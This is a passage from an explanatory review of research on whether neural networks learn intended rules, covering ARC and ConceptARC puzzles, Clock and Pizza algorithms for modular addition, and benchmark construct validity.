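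The network with the longer history also predicted orbits more accurately, so someone choosing between the two by prediction error would pick the one that fits ellipses. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would do better on unfamiliar systems. A planet moving fast enough to escape its sun would be a good test, because Newton's law still applies but the path is no longer an ellipse. A network that learned only to fit ellipses should predict that the planet will come back.

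## Grid puzzles: right answers from unintended rules

The orbit network learned from millions of examples of one law. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a solver must infer each rule from only a few examples. François Chollet published this collection of puzzles in 2019 to test humanlike reasoning. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver must apply the rule to a new grid and get every cell right. The rules draw on ideas that Chollet thought were close to innate in people, such as objects, counting and simple geometry.

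ConceptARC, which Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell published in 2023, is a set of simpler puzzles of the same kind. It covers 16 concepts, such as "above and below" and "inside and outside". Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each, for a total of 480 test grids.

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi et al., 2025) describes a ConceptARC puzzle in which the input is a row of colours and the answer is the colour in the middle. Language models usually receive these puzzles as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was instead to find the digits that occur least often and choose the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one. This rule fitted all the examples and produced the right answer.

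Both rules give 4 for the row 1, 4, 6. If the row is 4, 1, 6, the middle colour is 1, but Claude's rule still gives 4, so this row would work as a diagnostic test. Someone looking at a picture of the puzzle would be unlikely to think of Claude's rule, because colours have no numerical order.

### Where ARC scores stand

The original ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1, was hard for language models until late 2024, when a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 88%. Beger and colleagues say that reasoning models have since exceeded human performance on it, though that depends on which people they are compared with. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report from the organisation that runs the tests, says that two people who tried the private test puzzles scored 97% and 98%. The average person does worse, with Beger and colleagues citing an average of 64% on a somewhat easier public set.

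ARC-AGI-2 is harder, and ARC Prize (2025) reported that the best entry in that year's contest scored 24%. The leaderboard's human score of 100% means only that at least two of the people who tried each puzzle solved it. A forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, argues that about 53% would be a fairer human score and that AI systems have passed it.

ARC-AGI-3 uses interactive puzzles. Scores on all three tests depend only on results, so on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 an unintended rule like Claude's "second smallest digit" can get the same score as the intended one.

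### Asking for the rule as well as the grid

Beger and colleagues gave the 480 ConceptARC tasks to three reasoning models from 2025: o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model had to return the output grid and a rule in words. The researchers varied whether the puzzles came as text or images, how much the model could reason, and whether it could run Python code. For comparison, they used unpublished human answers from the original ConceptARC study, in which people saw images, drew the output grid and wrote their rule.

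The researchers then sorted the rules by hand. A "correct-intended" rule captures the idea the puzzle's designers had in mind. A "correct-unintended" rule fits the examples in some other way, and an "incorrect" rule doesn't fit them.

All three kinds of rule appeared in a puzzle where the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Claude stated that rule. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, then by colour number, and remove the first two. This unintended rule fitted the examples, but Gemini's output grid was wrong. o3's rule, to remove all the smallest objects, didn't fit the examples.

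To check the labels, four people independently classified the same 192 rules. Any two of them agreed 84.8% of the time on average, with a mean Cohen's kappa of 0.70. Kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Given these figures, two people would agree about half the time by chance alone. The labels are therefore fairly reliable, though two people would disagree on roughly one rule in seven.

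### When accuracy overstates competence

The table shows results with a medium amount of reasoning and access to Python. The first two columns give percentages of all 480 tasks, and the third gives the percentage of correct grids that came with an unintended or incorrect rule. The intended-rule figures for text and for people follow from the paper's detailed breakdown.

| Solver and input | Right grid | Intended rule | Right grids with another rule |
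|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6 | 57 | 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4 | 46 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0 | 57 | 19 |
| o3, images | 29.2 | 40.0 | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8 | 23.5 | 21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9 | 14.4 | 39 |
| People, images | 73 | at least 54 | 7 |

When the puzzles were given as text, o3 got slightly more grids right than people did, but about 27% of its right answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% for people. Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy on text puzzles overstates the models' competence at humanlike abstraction.

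This conclusion fits o3 and Gemini better than Claude. Claude stated the intended rule about as often as o3 did, although its grid accuracy was 20 percentage points lower. It also stated the intended rule slightly more often than it produced the right grid. Some of its grids counted as wrong only because of their format. Accepting those would raise its accuracy to 59.2%, which is still close to the share of tasks for which it stated the intended rule.

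The difference between o3's 27% and the human 7% is also less certain than it looks. The researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the human rules that came with correct grids, because they were missing, unclear or didn't answer the question. If all of these people had used unintended or incorrect rules, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, because someone who writes a vague rule may still have understood the puzzle. Excluding these cases gives about 9%, which is probably more accurate.

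The original study also collected no rules from people who got the grid wrong, so we know only that people found the intended rule in at least 54% of attempts. The true figure could be much higher. We can use the data to compare right answers, but not to determine whether people find the intended rule more often overall.

### When accuracy understates competence

With images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. For o3, the figures were 40.0% and 29.2%. Often the main problem was that the models misread the grid. They misjudged its size, put objects slightly out of place or confused the colours. The researchers found such visual errors in 49% of o3's answers and 77% of Gemini's. Without Python, o3 got only 5.6% of grids right, apparently because it could not use image-processing software.

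The difference between 40.0% and 29.2% is the net result of two opposite kinds of mismatch. In about 20% of tasks, o3 stated the intended rule but produced a wrong grid. In another 9%, it produced the right grid with an unintended or incorrect rule. Accuracy therefore understated o3's competence on some tasks and may have overstated it on others.

Stating the intended rule but producing a wrong grid is a good example of a performance failure. We can separate finding a rule from applying it because the models did much better when the same puzzles came as text. But o3 also stated the intended rule less often with images than with text, so poor vision seems to have made the rules harder to find as well as to apply.

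### Did the models use the rules they stated?

A model's stated rule is weak evidence if the model found its answer in some other way. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, described schoolbook addition when it had used a different method. Beger and colleagues therefore checked whether each stated rule matched the grid the model gave with it. The two matched in over 90% of the cases they examined, for every model and both kinds of input.

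This check seems to have been lenient. With images, the researchers judged that o3's rule matched its grid 97.4% of the time, yet in about a fifth of tasks o3 gave the intended rule and a wrong grid. A grid that follows the intended rule exactly can't be wrong, so the researchers must have overlooked many visual slips.

A match also can't show which of two rules a model used when both produce the same grid. If o3 had found the middle colour by sorting digits and then described the intended rule, its stated rule would still have matched its answer. Wrong answers are more informative, because a model that states an unintended rule and makes the specific mistake that rule would produce probably used it, for the same reason that a horse tapping 14 for 3 plus 4 was probably watching the questioner.

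When the puzzles were given as text, o3 stated an unintended rule for 52% of its wrong grids, and its rules and grids nearly always matched. Based on the published percentages, o3 got the grid right in about 96% of tasks where it stated the intended rule, 55% where it stated an unintended one, and 35% where its rule was incorrect. This doesn't prove that o3 used the rules it stated, because harder puzzles could lower both the quality of the rule and the accuracy of the grid. But the rules probably had something to do with the answers.

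An incorrect rule can also give a right answer by luck. In one puzzle, the examples suggested that the answer must be a line along either the top or the right side of the grid. A model that recognized this but not what determined the side could guess and be right about half the time. It would get all three test grids right about one time in eight.

The researchers also ran each model three times on 48 of the tasks, using text and no Python. The overall percentages hardly changed, but only 54% to 56% of tasks got the same rule label in all three runs. Any two runs agreed on 66% to 71% of labels. Some of this variation may come from the labellers, but they agreed with each other about 85% of the time, so much of it probably comes from the models.

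The same trained network, o3, came up with different rules on different attempts at a puzzle, so we can't say that it has a particular rule for that puzzle. The results measure how often a model finds the intended rule, and we can't predict much about its next attempt from a single one.

### Who decides which rule is intended?

Kripke's argument applies directly to these puzzles, because many rules fit any three examples. Beger and colleagues accept this and say unintended rules aren't errors. Their labels measure agreement with the designers, so "competence" in their conclusion means the ability to find the kind of rule people would find.

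The designers' choice isn't arbitrary, though. Most people whose rules the researchers could classify found the intended one without being told it. Chollet also stated in advance that a simple rule about objects, numbers and space should count as a better description than a complicated one. A rule that sorts colours by their code numbers fails this standard, because the codes only record the grid.

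Some unintended rules would also fail on new grids. One puzzle required finding the bottom shape in a pile of overlapping shapes. Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of its surrounding rectangle. This worked for every example and would have worked for all three test grids, but it would fail if the bottom shape were nearly solid. We can make grids on which the two rules give different answers and see which answer people consider right, so we don't have to rely on the designers' opinion.

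The domain of a rule is harder to settle. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) discusses an ARC puzzle with 3 × 3 grids in which the position of a grey cell decides the colour of its row. A program by the researcher Michael Moffitt generates more grids of this size. Another, by the researcher Michael Hodel, makes wider grids, splits them into three regions, and colours each row according to the region that contains the odd cell. Both versions of the rule fit the original examples.

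The choice of test grids can decide the result. When Beger, Yi and Mitchell asked five models to write programs for the rules of 400 ARC puzzles, between 57% and 79% of the programs passed on grids close to the original examples, but only about 3% passed on Hodel's broader grids. A person who saw only the original examples would have had little reason to expect the broader versions, so the 3% figure doesn't show that the models had learned almost none of the rules.

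The models also received the puzzles as digits, while people did not. "Second smallest" is an obvious property to consider when the input is digits, and nobody has tested whether people would use such rules if they saw digits too. Beger and colleagues reply that others have taken high scores on this same text format as evidence of humanlike abstraction. This is a good reply if the claim is that accuracy can mislead, but it doesn't show that models would differ from people under the same conditions.

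The results with images allow a fairer comparison. When o3 saw images, 30% of its right grids still came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 7% for people. But the 30% is based on only 140 grids. o3 could also use Python to turn the images into numbers, and a misread image can make an ordinary mistake look like a shortcut.

Language models sometimes infer rules in humanlike ways. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, used a task in which the solver sees small sets of objects and has to learn which ones count as "wudsy". The hidden rule might be "blue or small, but not both". They found that language models matched people's behaviour at least as well as the best earlier computational models did. The language models read descriptions such as "medium blue rectangle", so they didn't have to find the objects in a table of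 digits. The digits may explain some of the strange rules in ConceptARC.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) raises a broader objection, that nobody has established which abilities ARC measures or how closely its scores correlate with other measures of intelligence. If that is right, even a model that always found the intended rule would have shown only that it is good at puzzles about visible grids. Much human abstraction depends on language and concerns things nobody can see.

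### Replacing the digits with other symbols

Beger and colleagues also ran a preliminary test for reliance on the digits. They replaced 0 to 9 with symbols such as !, ? and & in the public evaluation puzzles for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, then ran GPT-5.2 twice on each version. The table gives the percentage of right answers in the two runs.

| Puzzles | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2, 80.8 | 63.2, 67.1 |
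| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5, 23.5 | 16.8, 13.5 |

The drop of about 14 points on ARC-AGI-1 is much larger than the difference between runs with the same symbols. Beger and colleagues suggest that models such as GPT-5.2 have trained on ARC puzzles and become too dependent on the usual digits. The symbols shouldn't matter to someone who follows the intended rules, so the drop is good evidence that the model's success depends partly on the format.

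However, it isn't clear that the model was using numerical shortcuts. Unfamiliar symbols may be harder to process, as with sums written in letters. A better control would keep the digits but shuffle which colour each one stands for. If accuracy stayed high, the unfamiliar symbols would be the likely cause of the earlier drop. If accuracy fell as much as it did with the symbols, the model probably relied on the order of the usual digits or on its memory of the published puzzles.

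GPT-5.2 also kept about four fifths of its ARC-AGI-1 score with the new symbols. Most of its success on those puzzles therefore didn't depend on the digits, though the model could still have used unintended rules based on size, density or position.

### Newer models

There seems to be no published repeat of the rule-labelling study on models from 2026. Two related studies tested newer models in other ways.

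*PotARCin* avoids human labels by asking models to write each rule as a Python program, which the researchers run on hundreds of grids. It then tests four other uses of the rule: judging whether five pairs of grids follow it, inventing a new pair, repairing a faulty pair, and working backwards from an output to a possible input. The table gives percentages for the 400 training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. The last column shows how often a model would pass all five tests if its failures on them were independent.

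| Model | Right grid | Correct program | All five tests | All five, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1 | 79.2 | 58.2 | 40.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 66.8 | 37.6 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2 | 73.6 | 46.6 | 34.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9 | 56.6 | 20.6 | 8.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4 | 64.5 | 38.6 | 20.1 |

Gemini and Claude score almost the same on the ordinary ARC test, but their rates of passing all five tests differ by 20.6 points. On 50 new puzzles, no model passed all five tests more than 8% of the time.

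Much of the drop from the ordinary score comes from requiring five successes in a row, which would lower the score of any solver that sometimes makes mistakes. The researchers compared five different tests with five attempts at the same test, on 20 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already passed. The different tests exposed a failure 25.5% of the time and the repeated ones 20.2%, so repetition alone would have revealed most of the unreliability.

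Beger, Yi and Mitchell also say that models frequently contradict rules they have stated correctly. When a model's program was correct and its answer to another test was wrong, the two agreed only 21.1% of the time. But a fully correct program has to disagree with a wrong answer, so this figure would be low for any model. (It isn't zero because a program counted as correct if it passed the puzzle's own examples, and some of these programs failed on other grids.)

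A more useful figure is how often a model went wrong after writing a correct program. Pooling the published counts for the five models gives error rates of about 7% when judging pairs, 16% when inventing them and 10% when working backwards. These inconsistencies are real but fairly modest. Each test also began in a new conversation, so the model had to infer the rule again and may have found a different one.

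Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, built 1,600 new puzzles around the same 16 concepts, each with three examples and ten test grids. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the test grids right. It solved at least one test grid in 93% of puzzles but all ten in only 23%. With just one test grid per puzzle, many of the partly solved puzzles would have looked fully solved.

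Faulty puzzles don't explain the low figure, since people checked every puzzle and at least one model solved all ten grids in 69% of the puzzles. Random mistakes could explain some of it, because a model that had the right rule but a 10% chance of getting each grid wrong would solve all ten only about 35% of the time. Qwen also saw each grid separately, so it may have used the intended rule for some grids and another rule for the rest.

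In a further experiment, Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network on the examples from these puzzles. With three examples per puzzle, it got 18% of the test grids right and solved all ten test grids in 2% of puzzles. With 24 examples, it got 77% right and solved all ten in 58% of puzzles. More examples give the network more practice, but they also rule out more of the unintended rules that fit the first three.

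## Modular addition: every answer right, but which algorithm?

Grid puzzles are open to dispute because many rules can fit three examples. Modular addition is much less ambiguous because a researcher can test a small network on every possible input. The answers then show which rule the network computes, but not which algorithm it uses. A claim about the algorithm is the strongest of the three things people can mean by "the network has learned addition".

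Modular addition is addition on a clock face. A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. In general, you add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by p, the number of hours on the clock. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers with p = 59. The inputs run from 0 to 58, so there are 59 × 59 = 3,481 ordered pairs. They trained on a random 80% of these and kept only the networks that got all the rest right.

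A network that gets all 3,481 pairs right computes addition modulo 59. No rival rule survives, because there is no input left on which it could give a different answer. (Hu and colleagues' leave-square-out test also produced failures on modular addition, but in networks trained with part of the table missing.)

### Clock: adding the angles

Zhong and colleagues compared two algorithms. Nanda, Chan and colleagues had already found one of them, now known as Clock, inside a transformer. Both algorithms begin by placing each number a on a circle, at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p. The whole number k, called the frequency, is the number of times the numbers 0 to p − 1 wind round the circle. On an ordinary clock, p is 12 and k is 1, so each hour takes up 30 degrees.

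Clock then adds the two angles. The network has only the coordinates of the points, but it can get the coordinates of the summed angle by multiplying them:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa × cos wb − sin wa × sin wb

sin w(a + b) = cos wa × sin wb + sin wa × cos wb

Finally, the network gives every possible answer c a score, or logit, and picks the highest:

Clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other.

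On the ordinary clock, 10 + 3 = 1. The number 10 is at 300 degrees, or (0.50, −0.87), and 3 is at 90 degrees, or (0, 1). The products give (0.87, 0.50), the point at 30 degrees, where 1 is. So the answer 1 scores 1, and its neighbours 0 and 2 each score 0.87.

### Pizza: averaging the points

Pizza, the algorithm that Zhong and colleagues discovered, averages the two points. For 10 and 3, the average is (0.25, 0.07), which is well inside the circle at an angle of 15 degrees, half the correct answer's angle of 30 degrees. The midpoint of two points on a circle always lies either at half the sum of their angles or directly opposite, so doubling its angle gives the right position in both cases.

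Doubling an angle sounds as if it needs multiplication too, but a network can get close with absolute values:

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

These networks can easily compute absolute values, because their basic unit, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, and ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals |x|. In the example, 0.25 − 0.07 gives 0.18 for the first coordinate of the doubled angle. The same subtraction with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives 0.09 for the second. The point (0.18, 0.09) lies at about 27 degrees, closer to 1 than to any other hour. Trained networks combine many more terms, and one that Zhong and colleagues analysed used 44 units for a single circle.

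With exact doubling, the scores are:

Pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is Clock's score. The first depends on the difference between the inputs and measures how far the midpoint is from the centre. For 10 + 3 this distance is 0.26, so the right answer scores 0.26. For 7 + 6, which also comes to 1, the right answer scores 0.97. Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 in both sums.

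Pizza fails when the two numbers are directly opposite. The midpoints of 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 all fall at the centre of the clock, although their sums differ. When p is 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the first factor is still only about 0.03 for the worst pairs. Trained networks compensate by adding up scores from several circles with different frequencies, since two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another.

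### Two measures

Zhong and colleagues studied two networks closely. Model B was a standard one-layer transformer. Its attention computes weights from the input and multiplies the information it moves by those weights, so it can supply the products that Clock needs. In Model A, they fixed the attention weights at a constant, so the network adds the two points and passes the result on.

Their first measure asks whether the right answer's score depends on the difference between the inputs:

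distance irrelevance = (average spread of the score among pairs with the same difference) / (spread over all pairs)

Spread here means standard deviation. Under Pizza, pairs with the same difference have the same score, so the measure is 0. A value near 1 means the difference hardly affects the score.

The second measure, gradient symmetry, compares how a score responds to small changes in each of the two points. The gradient for a point is the direction of movement that raises the score fastest. The researchers computed it for both inputs and took the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the directions agree, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. They averaged this over 100 random combinations of inputs and candidate answer. Pizza adds the points before doing anything else, so the same small change to either point has the same effect, and the measure is 1. For Clock,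 the formula implies that the two directions differ by the angle w(a − b). For 10 and 3 that is 210 degrees, which gives a similarity of −0.87, and the average over all pairs is 0.

| | Gradient symmetry | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza formula | 1 | 0 |
| Model A (constant attention) | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Model B (standard attention) | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| Clock formula | 0 | undefined |

Model A is close to Pizza on both measures. Model B is clearly different from Model A, but its gradient symmetry differs noticeably from what a pure Clock would give. The last entry reflects a weakness of distance irrelevance. An exact Clock would give every right answer the same score, so the measure would be zero divided by zero. On a real network of this kind, it measures variation caused by the network's imperfections.

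The formulas can also be fitted to a network's scores directly. After Zhong and colleagues had cut Model A down to one circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula 75%. Seen alone, 75% might pass for decent evidence of Clock. But Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, made up a set of pure Pizza scores and found that Clock's formula explained 81% of their variation. The figure follows from the algebra, because Pizza's extra factor has a mean of 2/π and a mean square of 1/2:

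(2/π)² / (1/2) ≈ 0.81

A formula's fit therefore says little until someone has fitted the rival formula as well.

### How the choice shifts with design

Zhong and colleagues varied the mix of constant and standard attention to see what determines which algorithm a network learns. Networks with mostly constant attention scored as Pizza and those with mostly standard attention as Clock, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. In wider networks the boundary moved towards standard attention, and at a width of 1,024 they eventually got a network with fully standard attention that scored as Pizza (0.995 for gradient symmetry and 0.156 for distance irrelevance). They suggest that extra width helps the ordinary layers more than it helps attention. Some networks may also run Clock on one circle and Pizza on another.

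These results cover only the networks that arranged the numbers in neat enough circles, which were 34% of the one-layer transformers and between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones. In others, the numbers lay along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of those networks for later work. So a network that gets every answer right isn't necessarily using one of the two algorithms.

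### What the outputs can and cannot reveal

Clock and Pizza give the same final answer on every input, so no test based only on final answers can tell them apart.

The scores are behavioural evidence if behaviour includes more than the final answer. An outsider could calculate distance irrelevance from them alone, for any network whose scores are available. A network would be harder to judge if only its probabilities were available, because probabilities preserve the gaps between scores but not the scores themselves. Pizza should still leave some trace, because it narrows those gaps for nearly opposite numbers.

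Measuring gradient symmetry requires access to the network's internals, because the inputs are whole numbers and can't be varied slightly from outside. So does the experiment in which Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from each network, which made the difference in procedure show up in the answers. Model A's accuracy fell to 33% overall and to zero at particular differences between the inputs, as the Pizza formula predicts for nearly opposite numbers, while Model B's accuracy didn't depend on the difference.

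Even a full table of scores doesn't determine which algorithm the network uses. A network could run Clock and then multiply the result by Pizza's extra factor, or it could store all the scores. We can reasonably dismiss both because training is unlikely to produce them, but that reason is based on how networks learn, not on the scores. Zhong and colleagues also proved that the extra factor appears whenever a network combines the two points symmetrically by addition. The pattern is therefore evidence that the network added the points, but not much evidence of how it then doubled the angle.

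*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that, for that step, Zhong and colleagues listed the relevant layer's outputs for all possible inputs and saw that they had the right form. They tested this part of the network by its behaviour, as others test a whole network, though they did trace the weights of one simpler network by hand. A mechanistic explanation can easily treat part of a network as a black box in this way.

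### One procedure under both?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one procedure, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

The exact theorem is an old result about remainders: each pair of remainders modulo 7 and 13 fits exactly one number below 91. For example, only 10 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. So one can add modulo 91 by adding modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately, then finding the number that matches both results. The numbers that share a given remainder are evenly spaced and form a set called a coset, and the answer is the number below 91 that belongs to both cosets.

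That can't work for 59, because 59 is prime. McCracken and colleagues say that networks use looser sets, called approximate cosets. For example, a neuron's response might rise and fall with a frequency of 17. Since 17 × 7 = 119, which is one more than twice 59, moving seven places along takes the wave through two full turns and 1/59 of another. The neuron therefore responds almost equally to 0, 7, 14, 52 and 45, which form one such set. Neurons with other frequencies group the numbers differently, and the right answer is the number that best fits all the groups.

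They tested this on both kinds of transformer and on plain networks without attention, with one to four layers. In the first layer, the input to nearly every neuron was close to the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b. When they replaced the neurons with fitted waves, the networks still got every answer right under most training settings.

The account also makes a prediction about how many frequencies a network needs. If it has m random ones, then with probability ρ the right answer leads every other by more than δm, provided that:

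m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

Here n is the size of the clock. With ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, five frequencies are enough for n = 59, and nine are enough for a clock a hundred times larger. The number of frequencies in trained networks did grow roughly with the logarithm of n. For n = 66, where exact cosets exist, the frequencies that produce them also appeared in the networks more often than others.

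McCracken and colleagues compare this to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a network of connected points. Two programs can both run this search but store the points differently, and their machine code may then look nothing alike. So "which algorithm?" has more than one right answer, depending on the level of detail. Zhong and colleagues were asking how the network combines a and b, and multiplying and averaging are different ways to do that. The approximate Chinese Remainder account does not specify how a and b are combined, so it can hold for both.

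A fair criticism of the general account is that it unifies the two earlier descriptions by leaving out what they disagreed about. Both already put the numbers on circles at several frequencies, and much of the approximate version restates that. But a network that stored the table of sums would not fit the general account, and neither earlier description predicted the logarithmic growth.

Sun and Toneva (2026) similarly argue, in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, that we can't sensibly say whether two networks share an algorithm until we choose a level of description. To test for equivalence, they make many variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour, then check whether a network's internal activity is more like that of its own variants than that of the other network. If it isn't, they count the two networks as equivalent.

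They tried this on networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. All 600 were at least 96% accurate. The test distinguished the six procedures, but average similarity was 0.43 among the sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting. So the networks follow six algorithms or two, depending on how finely one distinguishes algorithms. Clock and Pizza networks would be an obvious next case for this test.

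### Does Clock occur at all?

Several members of McCracken's group later made a stronger claim in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They say that Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice, and that both kinds of transformer use the algorithm Zhong and colleagues called Pizza.

Their evidence is the shape formed by the activity of all the neurons that share a frequency. If a network averages two points on a circle, the results for all pairs fill a disc, whereas adding the angles should give results that lie on a circle. The researchers downloaded one of Zhong's Clock networks and found a disc, almost identical to the one in a Pizza network. They also trained 703 networks of each design. In both kinds of transformer, most neurons responded most strongly when a and b were close together. Zhong and colleagues had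 treated this dependence on the difference between a and b as Pizza's signature.

They included a plain network that receives the two numbers side by side instead of adding them. It has no attention to do the multiplying, yet it had low gradient symmetry and high distance irrelevance, the supposed marks of Clock. Zhong and colleagues had noticed something similar in an appendix. The two measures may show whether a network adds its inputs at the start, but a "Clock" reading doesn't show that it multiplies them the way Nanda and colleagues described.

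The claim that Clock never occurs is less secure. The theorem behind it assumes that each first-layer neuron receives a wave in a plus a wave in b, which already excludes products of the two. This assumption holds well but not perfectly. According to an appendix, some neurons in the standard transformers also carry a term in a + b, as Clock would require. The two kinds of transformer also differ more than Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest when they call them very close on every measure. On the paper's own scale of difference, the gap in gradient symmetry is 0.78, which its table labels "very strong", while the gap in distance irrelevance is 0.21. It seems more likely that standard attention adds a little Clock to a mostly Pizza-like network, which would also explain why Model B's gradient symmetry was 0.33 and not 0.

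### Further descriptions in 2026

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, describe the computation as a majority vote. They studied networks with one hidden layer that add the two inputs and then apply a ReLU or, in most of the theory, a square. Each neuron has a single frequency and gives a noisy signal about the answer. The neurons at each frequency are spread evenly round the circle, so much of the noise cancels when the network adds their signals.

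With squares, a little trigonometry shows how this relates to Pizza. The combined score at one frequency is proportional to the left-hand side of this identity:

cos²(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b − c)) = ½ cos(w(a + b − c)) + ¼ cos(w(2a − c)) + ¼ cos(w(2b − c))

The left side is Pizza's formula with the first factor squared. The right side is half of Clock's score plus two smaller terms that peak at the wrong answers 2a and 2b. Once the network adds up enough frequencies, the right answer gets the highest score. The two sides are equal for every input, so measuring the scores cannot distinguish between the two descriptions. We can call this a weakened Pizza or a Clock with errors, whichever is more convenient.

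Sager and colleagues still treat Pizza as a distinct algorithm and report that none of their networks uses it. They trained networks on addition modulo 31 with about a dozen learning rules (methods of adjusting the weights). Distance irrelevance was above 0.97 in every case, and adding Pizza's formula to Clock's hardly improved the fit. But these networks receive the two numbers side by side, the design that scores high on distance irrelevance even without attention. The results rule out Pizza but don't show that the networks multiply as Nanda's did. For the two networks compared most closely, Clock's formula explained only 42% to 57% of the variation in scores. Sager and colleagues count the algorithm as the same because that part of the scores was enough to give the right answer on every held-out pair.

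Below the algorithm they distinguish another level, the circuit, which is how the computation is divided among the network's neurons. Standard training left the equivalent of 154 of the 256 first-layer neurons in use. When they evened out the size of the learning signal that each neuron received, the number rose to 254. Average accuracy on held-out pairs fell from 99.8% to 97.6%, or roughly nine mistakes in 384 sums, so strictly speaking these networks no longer computed addition modulo 31.

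Networks that spread the computation widely were also more robust when the researchers deleted neurons at random, while networks that concentrated it learned subtraction about twice as fast. Knowing that both kinds used the same algorithm would not have been enough to predict either result.

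## What a claim that a system has learned a rule should report

Some of the disputes described so far would have been easier to settle if the original papers had reported more. Zhang and colleagues did not report how much results varied across seeds for their logic networks, and Yan and colleagues compared sums in letters with sums in digits but used different prompts for the two. Several published standards cover what to report about a test, but most concern scores and need some additions to cover claims about rules.

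### Published standards

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its designers say it measures. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how often researchers check this. They searched six leading conferences for articles that introduced a benchmark, or standard test, for language models, and 29 specialists read the 445 that qualified. About 78% of the articles defined the ability they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

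At least 27% of the benchmarks used some items simply because they were easy to get, which can narrow a test's range without anyone noticing. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it wouldn't predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

Their eight-part checklist says that benchmark designers should define the ability and its scope, keep other abilities from affecting the score, choose representative items, and explain any reuse of old data. Designers should also check whether test items have leaked into training data (contamination), use statistics to compare models, analyse the errors, and justify the test as a measure of the ability.

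As an example, Bean and colleagues apply the checklist to GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. They judge it generally valid for school mathematics but want more clarity when people use it as evidence of "logical reasoning". They note that models do markedly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because the old ones had leaked into the training data.

The checklist treats an ability as a matter of degree, and designers can complete it without naming any rival rule that would earn the same score. Two of its items come close to requiring this. Designers should investigate whether failures correlate with something other than the intended ability, and they should include test questions that target known weaknesses, such as sensitivity to reordering. HANS would do well on both, but so could a test whose designers had never thought of word overlap.

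One of the review's authors has worked on measuring construct validity with statistics. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, starts from a model that psychologists use for surveys:

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one language model's benchmark scores, f is a shorter list of its underlying abilities, and e is error. The table L shows how strongly each score is linked to each ability. Suppose two of the benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath, both measure mathematical ability. Then both should have positive entries for that ability in L, and models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other, which is called convergent validity. A geography quiz should have a smaller entry for mathematical ability than either of them, which is called discriminant validity. Without discriminant validity, the scores might reflect only a general ability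 to do well on benchmarks.

Discriminant validity is often hard to establish for language models, because larger models do better at nearly everything. Kearns cites Ilić and Gignac's study of 591 models, in which the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.73 and a single general factor explained about 66% of the variation in scores. Kearns's method separates a model's size from its abilities and predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than an earlier method based on size.

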